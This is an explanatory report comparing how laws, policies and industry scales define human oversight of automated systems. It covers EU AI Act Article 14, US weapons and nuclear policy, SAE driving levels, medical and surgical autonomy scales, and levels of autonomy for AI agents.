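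The study can't show how common these problems are, because it covered only eight tutors on one course, who had used the new interface for about three weeks. The lack of a standard would still matter at the bank. Suppose the system freezes an account because of a large transfer abroad, and the customer later proves that she was buying a house. One auditor might record a mistake, and another might record a reasonable precaution. Unless the managers have decided how to classify such cases, a change in the measured error rate may only mean that a different auditor reviewed them.

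## What laws and policies mean by a human in the loop

Approval, veto, monitoring and later review give a person different powers, but laws and policies rarely name any of them. They more often call for human oversight, human judgement or a human in the loop, so a reader has to work out from the details what the person can do. Four questions help:

- Does a human examine every case?
- Can she act before the decision takes effect?
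- If she does nothing, does the decision fail to take effect?
- Does she have the authority to refuse?

At the invented bank, the answer to all four questions is yes when ten reviewers approve the freezes and spend six minutes on each. A single reviewer with a veto can act in time and has the authority to refuse, but she examines only some of the cases, and the other accounts freeze without her review.

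### Three terms from a European expert group

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI, which offer three approaches to human oversight:

| Term | What people are able to do |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Intervene in every decision cycle of the system |
| Human on the loop | Intervene during the design cycle, and monitor the system in operation |
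| Human in command | Oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decide when and how to use it |

The guidelines define "in the loop" as the ability to intervene, whether or not anyone uses it. The bank's single reviewer is therefore in the loop if she can veto any freeze, even though she has time to examine only 100 of the 1,000. Baum and Laux would classify her as on the loop, because the freezes go ahead without her.

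"On the loop" requires even less involvement in individual cases. Managers who help design the fraud system and then watch its daily totals would qualify, even though they could not stop a particular freeze. In the Human Rights Watch definitions, by contrast, an operator on the loop can override what the weapon does.

Being in command can include deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, setting how much discretion staff have, or making sure somebody can override a decision. The bank's directors would be in command if they could exempt accounts that receive wages from automatic freezing, even if they never saw a customer's file.

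The expert group considered keeping a human in the loop, with intervention in every decision cycle, neither possible nor desirable in many cases. It recommended more extensive testing and stricter governance where people can exercise less oversight. The group's 2020 self-assessment checklist kept the three definitions. Organisations follow the guidelines voluntarily. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had already stated that they were not legally binding.

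### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is binding, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not use the phrase "human in the loop". High-risk uses include selecting job applicants and assessing whether people can repay a loan. The bank's fraud system would probably fall outside the article, because the Act's entry on creditworthiness exempts systems that detect financial fraud. If the bank used similar software to decide on loans, Article 14 would apply.

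The company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
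- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These rules give somebody the authority to refuse, but they do not generally require anyone to examine every case or act before a decision takes effect. Suppose a lender's software rejects applications immediately, and staff can later reverse a rejection. The lender could cite the word "reverse" in Article 14 to claim that it has human oversight. A lender that requires an employee to approve each rejection could make the same claim.

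The lender that only reverses rejections might still break the law, which requires oversight to be effective and in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of its use. If a late correction does little for people who have already lost the house they wanted to buy, a regulator could decide that somebody has to check rejections earlier. Wilson and colleagues describe the legal meaning of effective oversight as complex and not yet clear.

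What the EU AI Act requires will take time to become clearer, because its obligations for high-risk uses do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most of these uses, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

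### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Suppose a football stadium's camera system matches a man in the queue to a name on its list of banned supporters. The stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

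This is approval, and the answer to all four questions is yes for every match that the stadium acts on. If either person refuses or doesn't answer, the man goes in. The rule doesn't cover supporters whom the system doesn't recognise, since there is no match to verify.

To see what a second person adds, suppose the invented bank adopted this rule for its 1,000 proposed freezes. Two examinations of each case would take 200 staff hours a day instead of 100. Suppose also that a reviewer spots 80 per cent of the mistaken proposals and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the correct ones. With one reviewer for each case, 10 of the day's 50 mistaken freezes would go ahead. With two, a mistaken freeze goes ahead only if both reviewers miss the mistake. If their errors are independent, this happens in

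0.2 × 0.2 × 50 = 2 cases.

But either reviewer can also block a correct freeze, so the number of rightly suspected accounts left open would rise from about 48 to about 93. The benefit shrinks if both reviewers rely on the same fraud score, because they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and in the worst case all ten would still get through.

An explanatory passage in the Act allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, and suggests that automatically logging both verifications in the system could be enough. Such a log would show that two people confirmed the match, but not that either of them compared the faces.

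EU or national law can drop the requirement for two people in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Appropriate levels of human judgement over weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the American rules for autonomous weapons and replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require a human in the loop.

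The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once somebody has activated it. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that locks on after launch can count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the missile will find only the intended target.

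A commander can therefore exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to switch on an autonomous weapon, even if she doesn't see each target. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits she intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Its operators must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.

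For operator-supervised weapons, the definition requires that the operator can end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". The operator has less power than the bank reviewer, whose veto prevents the freeze entirely, because the weapon may do some damage before the operator stops it.

The directive sets stricter rules for approving weapons than for approving attacks. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the forces receive them. Some weapons don't need this review, including supervised ones that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select objects such as missiles and not people. The requirement for appropriate human judgement still applies to the exempt weapons.

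The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets could fall outside it, even if a commander follows most of the recommendations. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) identifies a gap in the regulation of AI used to develop targets.

The 2023 version may soon be out of date. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the head of the department, now called the Secretary of War, 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but by early October no new version appeared to be public. In July, Tan (2026) argued for updating the definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, amid disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

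### The nuclear commitment

American nuclear policy does use the phrase, in a 2022 review that promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli quotes, banned federal agencies from using AI with the aim of removing that human.

This commitment comes closer to approval than the directive does, because it requires a human in every critical action. Software could not launch a missile just because no officer had objected. However, the commitment does not define "in the loop" and leaves open how much that person has to know or decide.

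The word "informing" extends the commitment to the information that reaches the President. Suppose software combines radar and satellite data into a warning of an attack, and an officer passes the warning on. A human has taken part, but if the officer sees only the software's conclusion, she has no independent grounds for doubting it. The commitment keeps machines from replacing the people who carry out a launch order, but it doesn't give those people a right to refuse the order.

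The status of the 2024 wording is uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reports that the June 2026 memorandum rescinded and replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security, which the framework accompanied. The defence authorisation act for 2025, a separate law, includes a related statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the President's decisions on nuclear weapons. Because a person must act to carry out the decision, the phrase excludes a system that launches unless somebody stops it.

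### One label, several powers

The table applies the four questions to each text. "Not specified" means the text leaves the matter to whoever designs or uses the system.

| Text | Does a human examine every case? | Can she act before the effect? | Does her silence prevent the effect? | Can she refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, "in the loop" | Not required | Implied, through intervention in every cycle | Not specified | Yes, by intervening |
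| EU guidelines, "on the loop" | No | Only through design, unless monitoring includes a power to intervene | Not specified | Not specified for individual cases |
| EU guidelines, "in command" | No | Yes, by not using the system | Not specified | Yes, for use of the system |
| AI Act, general rule | Not required | Not always required | Not specified | Yes |
| AI Act, biometric matches | Yes, two people, with exceptions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
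| Directive 3000.09 | Not required | Yes, at least when deciding to activate the weapon | Not specified for each target | Depends on the weapon |
| US nuclear commitment | Yes, for critical actions | Yes | Implied | Not specified |

Most of these texts require designers to give people a capability but do not require anyone to use it in a particular case. The exceptions are the rule on biometric matches and the nuclear commitment, which both require human action.

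A company could therefore relabel the same arrangement by choosing a different text. If the bank's reviewer has 15 minutes to veto each freeze, she is in the loop under the 2019 guidelines, and Crootof and colleagues would agree. Under the Human Rights Watch definitions, she would be on the loop. Lawyers applying Article 14 to a similar system for loans would call her role human oversight. If the system were a weapon, the directive would class it as autonomous and supervised by an operator.

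The same label can also describe different powers. In the nuclear commitment, "in the loop" means that a human has to act, while in the 2019 guidelines it means only that a human can intervene. "On the loop" can mean that a human can override each attack or, in the guidelines, that a human works on the design and then monitors the system.

American military officials have used these phrases inconsistently too. In 2021 an army colonel working on defences against drones told reporters that the forces lacked the authority to have a human out of the loop, though the directive contained no such general ban. DiNapoli writes that in 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision.

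NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes an unpublished revision of the doctrine for choosing targets. The doctrine defines current "human in the loop" systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about this by Bloomberg, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The two statements may be compatible, because the doctrine is partly about the future and the official did not define a critical decision. It is unclear from the reply whether a person would approve each target or only monitor the system as it chose them.

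### Reassurance without obligation

Humanwashing is mentioning a human to make a system sound safe. Wilson and colleagues compare it to greenwashing, in which a company makes a product sound better for the environment than it is. In both cases the company leaves out uncomfortable facts, such as, with humanwashing, how little the human can do. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to find out what effect the human has on decisions and whether there is evidence of it.

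Laws can encourage vague claims about human involvement by treating systems that have some of it more leniently. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the European Commission later withdrew. The directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to say that a human was involved without giving details.

Adding a human does not reliably improve decisions either. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance in tasks that involved making decisions and improved it in tasks that involved creating something. It also reduced performance where the AI was better than the people, and improved it where the AI was not. At the bank, a reviewer who is less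 accurate than the fraud system might reject more correct freezes than mistaken ones.

These are averages across many tasks, and a law may require human involvement for reasons other than accuracy. A customer may want someone to hear her explanation and take responsibility for the decision. But a bank that justifies having a human reviewer by claiming she catches mistakes should be able to show how many she catches.

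DiNapoli, an American army lawyer, objects that the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of a human's involvement. He gives the example of an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. An operator authorises it to fire, so she is formally in the loop, but she has so little time that some critics consider her out of it. He argues that if only a person's presence matters, somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on counts as much as somebody who understands the situation.

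He also argues that attention to the person at the controls distracts from the people who designed the controls. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Steering control had passed by accident from one station on the bridge to another, which confused the crew. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain. American transport safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The ship would have complied throughout the accident with a rule that required only a human at the helm.

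This criticism applies less to the directive than to officials' statements about humans in the loop, because the directive requires realistic testing, controls that trained operators can understand and senior approval of many weapons. DiNapoli thinks the department already applies a standard of meaningful human control, though in a disjointed form, and wants it to adopt that standard openly for targeting. He proposes a baseline test for the standard, without which "meaningful" could be as vague as "in the loop".

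No organisation has to follow the 2019 guidelines, so the complaint that official wording does not bind anyone applies most strongly to them. The directive binds the American forces, but the government can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Under the AI Act, companies that breach these duties will be liable to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's general rule on oversight is binding but imprecise, so a company may not know how much oversight is enough until a regulator or court decides.

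### The case for open wording

A precise rule about human involvement can require the wrong kind for some systems. In its draft, the expert group contrasted software that recommends songs with software that recommends a critical medical treatment, and concluded that the approach should be tailored to the situation. Nobody would benefit from having to approve every song before it played. Canada's rules for automated government decisions take a tailored approach, requiring more human involvement when more is at stake.

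The United States defended the word "appropriate" on similar grounds in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It argued that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. For Patriot crews, for example, the safer default depended on whether they faced mostly missiles or mostly friendly aircraft.

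Critics reply that the directive gives too little guidance on how to choose. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the directive's recognition of human judgement but considered the new version a missed opportunity to remove ambiguities. The Arms Control Association noted that the department had again failed to explain "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapons designer could cite that phrase to argue that a commander's decision to activate a weapon for ten minutes is enough, while a reviewing official could cite it to argue that somebody should see each target.

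Lawmakers could let organisations choose the arrangement but require them to disclose it. A bank, for example, could choose between approval and veto, but would have to state what happens when nobody responds and what share of cases a person examines. The AI Act requires some disclosure. Developers of high-risk systems must describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, but these go to the organisation that uses the system, so someone refused a loan may never see them.

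## Level scales for driving, medicine and other sectors

Most laws do not specify how much power the human has over each case, but several industries have numbered scales that describe it in more detail. The best known is the levels of driving automation, which the engineering society SAE International first published in 2014 in a standard called J3016. Later scales for surgery and diagnosis borrowed its numbering and some of its names, but a level 3 car, a level 3 surgical robot and a level 3 AI agent have little in common.

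### The driving task and its fallback

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an edition of J3016 prepared with the International Organization for Standardization, bases its levels on the "dynamic driving task". This is everything a driver does in real time, including steering, changing speed, watching the road, responding to hazards, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and when to travel.

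Part of the driving task is watching the road and responding to what happens on it. Whoever does this has to, for example, notice a cyclist, recognise her as a cyclist and act accordingly. Many systems can keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead but recognise only some hazards, so the driver has to look out for the rest.

The fallback is the response when a system fails or reaches the limits of its design. A person may take over the driving, or the car may come to a stable stop, which J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. A system that can drive may not be able to perform the fallback. For example, it might handle a motorway traffic jam but need a person to steer around the crash that caused it.

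Those limits are the operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. They can include the type of road, the weather, the speed and the time of day. One of J3016's examples is a lorry that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by a fixed route and only in daytime.

The six levels combine these elements:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
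|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4. High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
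| 5. Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At level 5, "unlimited" means all the road conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage, so the car may still pull over and wait in a blinding snowstorm.

A level describes the feature in use, and one car can have features at several levels. On one trip, a driver might use level 1 adaptive cruise control on an ordinary road and a level 3 feature in a motorway jam, then drive the last mile herself. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count towards the level because it acts only for a moment. Conventional cruise control doesn't count either, because it doesn't respond to other traffic.

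In September 2026, SAE International (2026) published a new edition under the same title, replacing the short names with fuller descriptions. Level 2 is now driver support for steering and speed with continual supervision by the driver, and level 4 is automated driving under defined conditions, with no need for a human to drive to reduce a risk. SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions and that J3016 is not a safety standard.

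According to Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a short Russian guide to the levels, Honda sold the first level 3 car in 2021 and Waymo offered the first level 4 taxi service in 2020. No system had reached level 5 by early 2026.

### Performing the task and having the final say

Sheridan and Verplank's scale covers a single decision, and mainly whether the human or the computer has the final say over it. J3016 covers who drives and who deals with a failure. Cases that share a level on one scale can therefore fall at different levels on the other.

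Suppose two cars have systems at level 2 of J3016. One proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it, while the other changes lanes by itself as the driver watches. Both are at level 2 because the driver has to watch the road and correct mistakes. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the first is at level 5 and the second is at level 7 or higher.

When a level 3 car and a level 4 car both brake for a pedestrian without consulting anybody, they are at the same point on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for that decision. Their J3016 levels differ because somebody has to be ready to take over the level 3 car if its system fails.

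A level 4 car can have a human in the loop. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car remains at level 4 because it still does all the driving, but if it waits for the assistant's instruction, this is approval, and the car stays where it is by default. Remote assistance is common enough that AVSC (2026), an industry consortium on automated vehicles, has published guidance on training remote assistants.

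SAE International describes its levels as nominal, meaning that the numbers are names and do not rank systems by quality, sophistication or order of introduction. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades, and they were easier to build than a level 3 car for open roads in bad weather. The standard also rules out fractions such as level 2.5. The levels are still ordered in one sense, because each step up moves part of the work from the driver to the system or removes a limit on where the system can work. Level 4 is therefore more automated than level 3 in how it divides the work, though the engineering is not necessarily more advanced.

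### The person who takes over at level 3

At level 2, a driver has to watch the road. At level 3, she can stop watching but has to take over when the system alerts her, and at level 4 she can go to sleep. The main objection to level 3 is that it relies on somebody who has stopped paying attention, and research on out-of-the-loop performance suggests that she may take over slowly and badly.

J3016 distinguishes monitoring from receptivity. A receptive person notices a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without listening for it. A level 3 user does not have to supervise the system, but she has to respond to its request to take over and to obvious failures, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side. She does not have to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror. The system has to make its request early enough for her to respond, and keep driving for at least several seconds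 afterwards. The car may also have a separate function that stops it in its lane if she still does nothing.

The distinction shows that level 3 does not require people to do the monitoring they are known to do badly. But noticing an alarm is only the first step in a takeover. At 108 kilometres an hour a car travels 30 metres a second, so ten seconds' notice gives the user 300 metres in which to look up, find out what is wrong, judge the traffic and begin to steer. Answering a telephone requires none of these steps. Stopping in a lane of fast traffic is also a poor substitute for having a driver steer to the hard shoulder.

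J3016 bases its levels on the role the designer expects the user to play, and does not claim that the user will perform it. So a user who has improperly fallen asleep in the driver's seat is still the "fallback-ready user". This is sensible for a classification, since a car shouldn't change level whenever somebody falls asleep. A "level 3" label is therefore no evidence that people can do what the manufacturer expects of them.

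The manufacturer also chooses the level. SAE International holds that no set of tests can conclusively establish the level, because it depends on what the designers intended. A level 4 prototype stays at level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. For the same reason, a feature that can stop safely by itself in most but not all circumstances is level 3 if its design relies on a person for the rest. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes a clearer line between levels 3 and 4 as the main change in that year's edition.

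Governments have begun to attach safety requirements to the levels. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that from July 2027 level 3 and 4 systems in China must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. The standard also covers the manoeuvres that reduce risk after a failure, and the information and training that users receive. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems won formal approval in June 2026.

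Such rules make the choice of level more important. If stricter rules begin at level 3, a manufacturer could avoid them by calling a capable system level 2 and telling drivers to keep watching. Drivers also do most of their supervising at level 2. In July 2026, Chinese officials said that 70.5 per cent of passenger vehicles had level 2 systems.

### Surgical robots

In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots in the journal *Science Robotics*. Their numbers run from 0 to 5, as in J3016, and the names of the top three levels are similar:

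| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement |
| 1. Robot assistance | Guides or limits the movements | Keeps continuous control |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a set task, such as a row of stitches | Specifies the task, watches and intervenes if necessary |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Works out possible strategies and carries one out | Selects or approves the strategy |
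| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

The word "conditional" means different things at level 3 of the driving and surgical scales. The surgeon approves a plan before the robot acts, whereas the driver takes over after the system reaches its limits. The surgical definition doesn't include calling for help in an emergency, though a hospital manager who knows the driving levels might assume that a level 3 robot will do so.

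In 2024 Audrey Lee and colleagues applied a version of these levels that starts at level 1 to the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots, with 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5. The FDA recognised only two of the robots as using machine learning, although the makers of several others advertised it.

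These counts of products do not show how many operations take place at each level, because surgeons may use one popular level 1 robot far more often than all the level 3 robots combined. Research has moved beyond the cleared products. In 2025 a team led by Johns Hopkins University reported a robot that clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders without human help. The organs were outside the body, so the robot did not have to deal with a patient's bleeding or breathing.

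### Diagnostic software and retinal screening

Danielle Bitterman and colleagues adapted the driving levels to medical AI in 2020. At the two lowest levels, software presents information or supports a decision, and a clinician interprets the result. From level 3 upwards, the software reaches the conclusion itself. A clinician is available as a backup at level 3, no backup is needed for certain kinds of patients at level 4, and none is needed for any patient at level 5. Bitterman and colleagues also linked the levels to liability, which would shift from the clinician towards the developer as the software took over.

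The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes that American doctors use for billing, has sorted software into three classes since 2022. Assistive software detects relevant data, for example by marking a spot on a scan. Augmentative software analyses or measures the data to produce something clinically meaningful, such as a risk score. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor being involved at the time.

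The AMA divides the autonomous class further, and these divisions closely match the arrangements at the invented bank:

| Autonomous level | What the software does | What the doctor has to do | Equivalent at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Offers a diagnosis or options for treatment | Act, or nothing happens | Approval |
| II | Starts the next step, with an alert and a chance to override | Object in time | Veto |
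| III | Starts the next step | Take the initiative to contest it | Monitoring or after-the-fact review |

Of the sector scales described here, this one states most clearly what happens if the human does not respond. J3016 would assign the same level to a system that acts only if a person approves and a system that acts unless a person objects, if the same person performed the rest of the driving task.

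Screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina and can cause blindness, shows how the classes work. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system called IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect the disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software returns an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in a year. By 2024 the FDA had cleared similar systems from two other companies.

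In the trial that supported the authorisation, Michael Abràmoff, the founder of the company that makes the system, and his colleagues tested it at ten primary care sites. It detected 87.2 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it. Suppose a hypothetical clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have more than mild disease. The software refers about 87 of those 100, along with about 84 patients without it. The remaining 829 go home, including about 13 whose disease was missed.

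A specialist examines each referred patient who keeps the appointment, so a human is in the loop for any treatment. But the 13 missed patients may not see a specialist for at least another year, and no human looks at their images in the meantime, so for them the human is out of the loop. The AMA's label "autonomous" correctly describes how the software reads the images, but it doesn't show that only the false alarms get checked.

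### No safe stop and no clear domain

A level 4 car is acceptable without a backup driver partly because it can stop. Diagnosis has no equally safe fallback. The retinal software can sensibly decline to judge a blurred photograph, but the patient's disease may get worse while she waits for a specialist. A surgical robot can stop moving, but the patient is still on the table and may be bleeding.

"High automation" is a stronger claim in medicine than on the road. The maker of a level 4 car has to show that the car can reach a reasonably safe state by itself. Medical software often has no such state, so unless a clinician is on hand, its maker has to show that patients are no worse off when the software fails than they would be under ordinary care.

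The operational design domain is also harder to define. J3016's level 3 and 4 systems are designed to recognise the limits of their domain and to prevent people from using them outside it. Retinal screening comes close to this. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for use with a particular camera, in adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy. But the software can't tell from a photograph whether a patient has recently begun to see floating spots, so staff have to ask, because this is a reason to send the patient straight to a specialist.

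For more general diagnosis, deciding whether a patient is inside the domain can require the diagnosis itself. Suppose a hospital has software that grades pneumonia on chest X-rays, and a patient's X-ray shows a shadow on one lung. She is inside the domain only if the shadow is pneumonia. If it is a tumour, the software may still grade it as pneumonia with high confidence. A driving system can measure the car's speed and detect rain before it takes over, whereas the hospital ordered the X-ray to find out what was wrong.

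A product's level also gives little information about how people use it. J3016 can assign a role to the driver because there is one driver's seat, and whoever sits in it has much the same controls and instructions. Hospitals, however, can use the same program in very different ways. If software marks suspicious spots on breast scans, a radiologist at one hospital might read every scan before she sees the marks, while radiologists at another read only the marked scans to save time. The program might be labeled "assistive" at both hospitals, but at the second it determines which scans a radiologist reads.

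A manufacturer could reply that the second hospital is misusing the product, as the sleeping driver misuses a level 3 car. That would be a fair answer about blame, but a patient who wants to know whether a doctor will look at her scan still needs a description of the hospital's routine.

### Trains, aircraft and ships

Urban railways have a simpler scale, the grades of automation. At grade 0 a driver runs the train by sight. Grade 1 adds equipment that can stop the train if it passes a signal or goes too fast. At grade 2, as on London's Victoria line, the train drives itself between stations, while a driver in the cab operates the doors and starts the train. At grade 3, as on London's Docklands Light Railway, the train has an attendant on board but no driver at the front. Grade 4 trains, such as those of the Copenhagen Metro, can run without staff on board.

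The grades depend on which jobs the staff on the train still do, so control room staff do not affect the grade. The driving model suits railways fairly well, because a train runs on a closed track and can usually stop. But stopping is not always safe. If a carriage catches fire in a tunnel, it may be better to keep going to the next station.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) groups AI into three levels. Level 1 AI assists a human, level 2 AI works in a team with a human, and level 3 AI is advanced automation. Each level has two parts. At level 1, systems in the first part improve the information a pilot receives, and those in the second help the pilot choose an action. This resembles the distinction between analysis and decision in the four-stage model. At level 3, the parts differ in how far a human can still safeguard what the system does. EASA's 2024 guidance covered only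 levels 1 and 2, and in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more detailed rules for trustworthy AI.

In 2018 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) defined four degrees of autonomy for ships so that it could check which of its treaties would need changes:

| Degree | Who is on board | Who controls the ship |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers | Seafarers, with some automated processes |
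| Two | Seafarers | People elsewhere, though the seafarers can take over |
| Three | Nobody | People elsewhere |
| Four | Nobody needed | The ship's own system |

A ship at degree three may have less automation than one at degree one. A person on shore may steer a crewless degree three ship by remote control and make every decision, while the crew of a degree one ship may leave the steering to an autopilot for days. The IMO stated that the degrees were not a hierarchy and that a ship could operate at more than one of them during a voyage. The degrees do serve their original purpose of identifying treaty rules that don't suit these ships, such as a requirement for a lookout on the bridge when no one is there. In 2025 the IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and to have a mandatory one in force from January 2032.

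### Roles for the users of AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses AI models to take actions, such as searching the web or running code, in pursuit of a request. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They named five levels after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
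|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and makes suggestions | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Give feedback and ask for changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Supply what is missing, and approve or refuse |
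| 5 | Observer | Makes all the decisions | Read the logs and switch the agent off |

They applied all five levels to one user's request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 2, it reads reports while she analyses the data. At level 3, it asks her which parts of the literature to explore further. At level 4, it chooses the data itself but asks her for a password and checks that she wants a short report with bullet points. At level 5, it delivers a finished report. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level, which supports their argument that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities.

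The approver at level 4 has less power than a bank reviewer who approves every freeze, because she sees only some of the agent's actions. She can specify in advance that certain actions need her approval, but otherwise the agent has to recognise which ones are consequential. Feng and colleagues accept that this may be difficult, and that users may approve requests without thinking. Their definition of a user also includes other AI systems, so the approver may not be human, and a company that wants a human in the loop has to specify that separately.

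Unlike SAE International, Feng and colleagues want outsiders to test an agent's level. They propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. The developer would submit evidence, an independent body would run its own tests, and a significant change to the agent would require a new certificate.

To find the level, the testers would first run the agent on tasks with no help from a user. If it failed to reach a chosen score, they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it passed. The least help the agent needed would determine its level. This test seems to measure ability as well as design. An incompetent agent that never consults anybody would fail the first round and might receive a low level, which would wrongly suggest that it involves its user. A competent agent that asks for approval, but carries on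 when nobody answers, would pass without help and count as level 5. That result is useful because it shows what the agent does by default when it gets no answer.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses the levels to measure risk. It treats levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high. It also scores 12 other features, including whether the agent's actions can be undone. Level 5 alone, or a high score on any one of these features, makes an agent high-risk. An agent that can only do arithmetic would therefore be high-risk at level 5, where its user is merely an observer.

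Feng and colleagues had used a similar calculator to show that an agent can be highly autonomous yet able to do very little. They also pointed out that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only one simple approval to do the same thing. A company that relied on the level alone would mistakenly spend effort on the calculator and too little on the agent with a careless approver. The framework's other 12 scores would correct only the second mistake.

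No scale for agents had become standard by September 2026. That month, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers did not even agree on what an agent is. A scale built around the user's role is also little help to users who don't know their role, and Lassiter and Bent cited a study by Shome and others in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

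### What each scale ranks

| Scale | What changes as the number or class rises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | The computer's authority over one decision, then how little it tells the human | Who takes over after a failure |
| J3016, cars | How much of the driving and the fallback the system performs, and where | Who approves a particular manoeuvre |
| Yang and colleagues, surgical robots | How much of the movement, planning and medical judgement the robot takes on | Who rescues the patient if the robot stops |
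| Bitterman and colleagues, medical AI | The software's part in reaching a conclusion, and how little backup it needs | How a particular hospital uses it |
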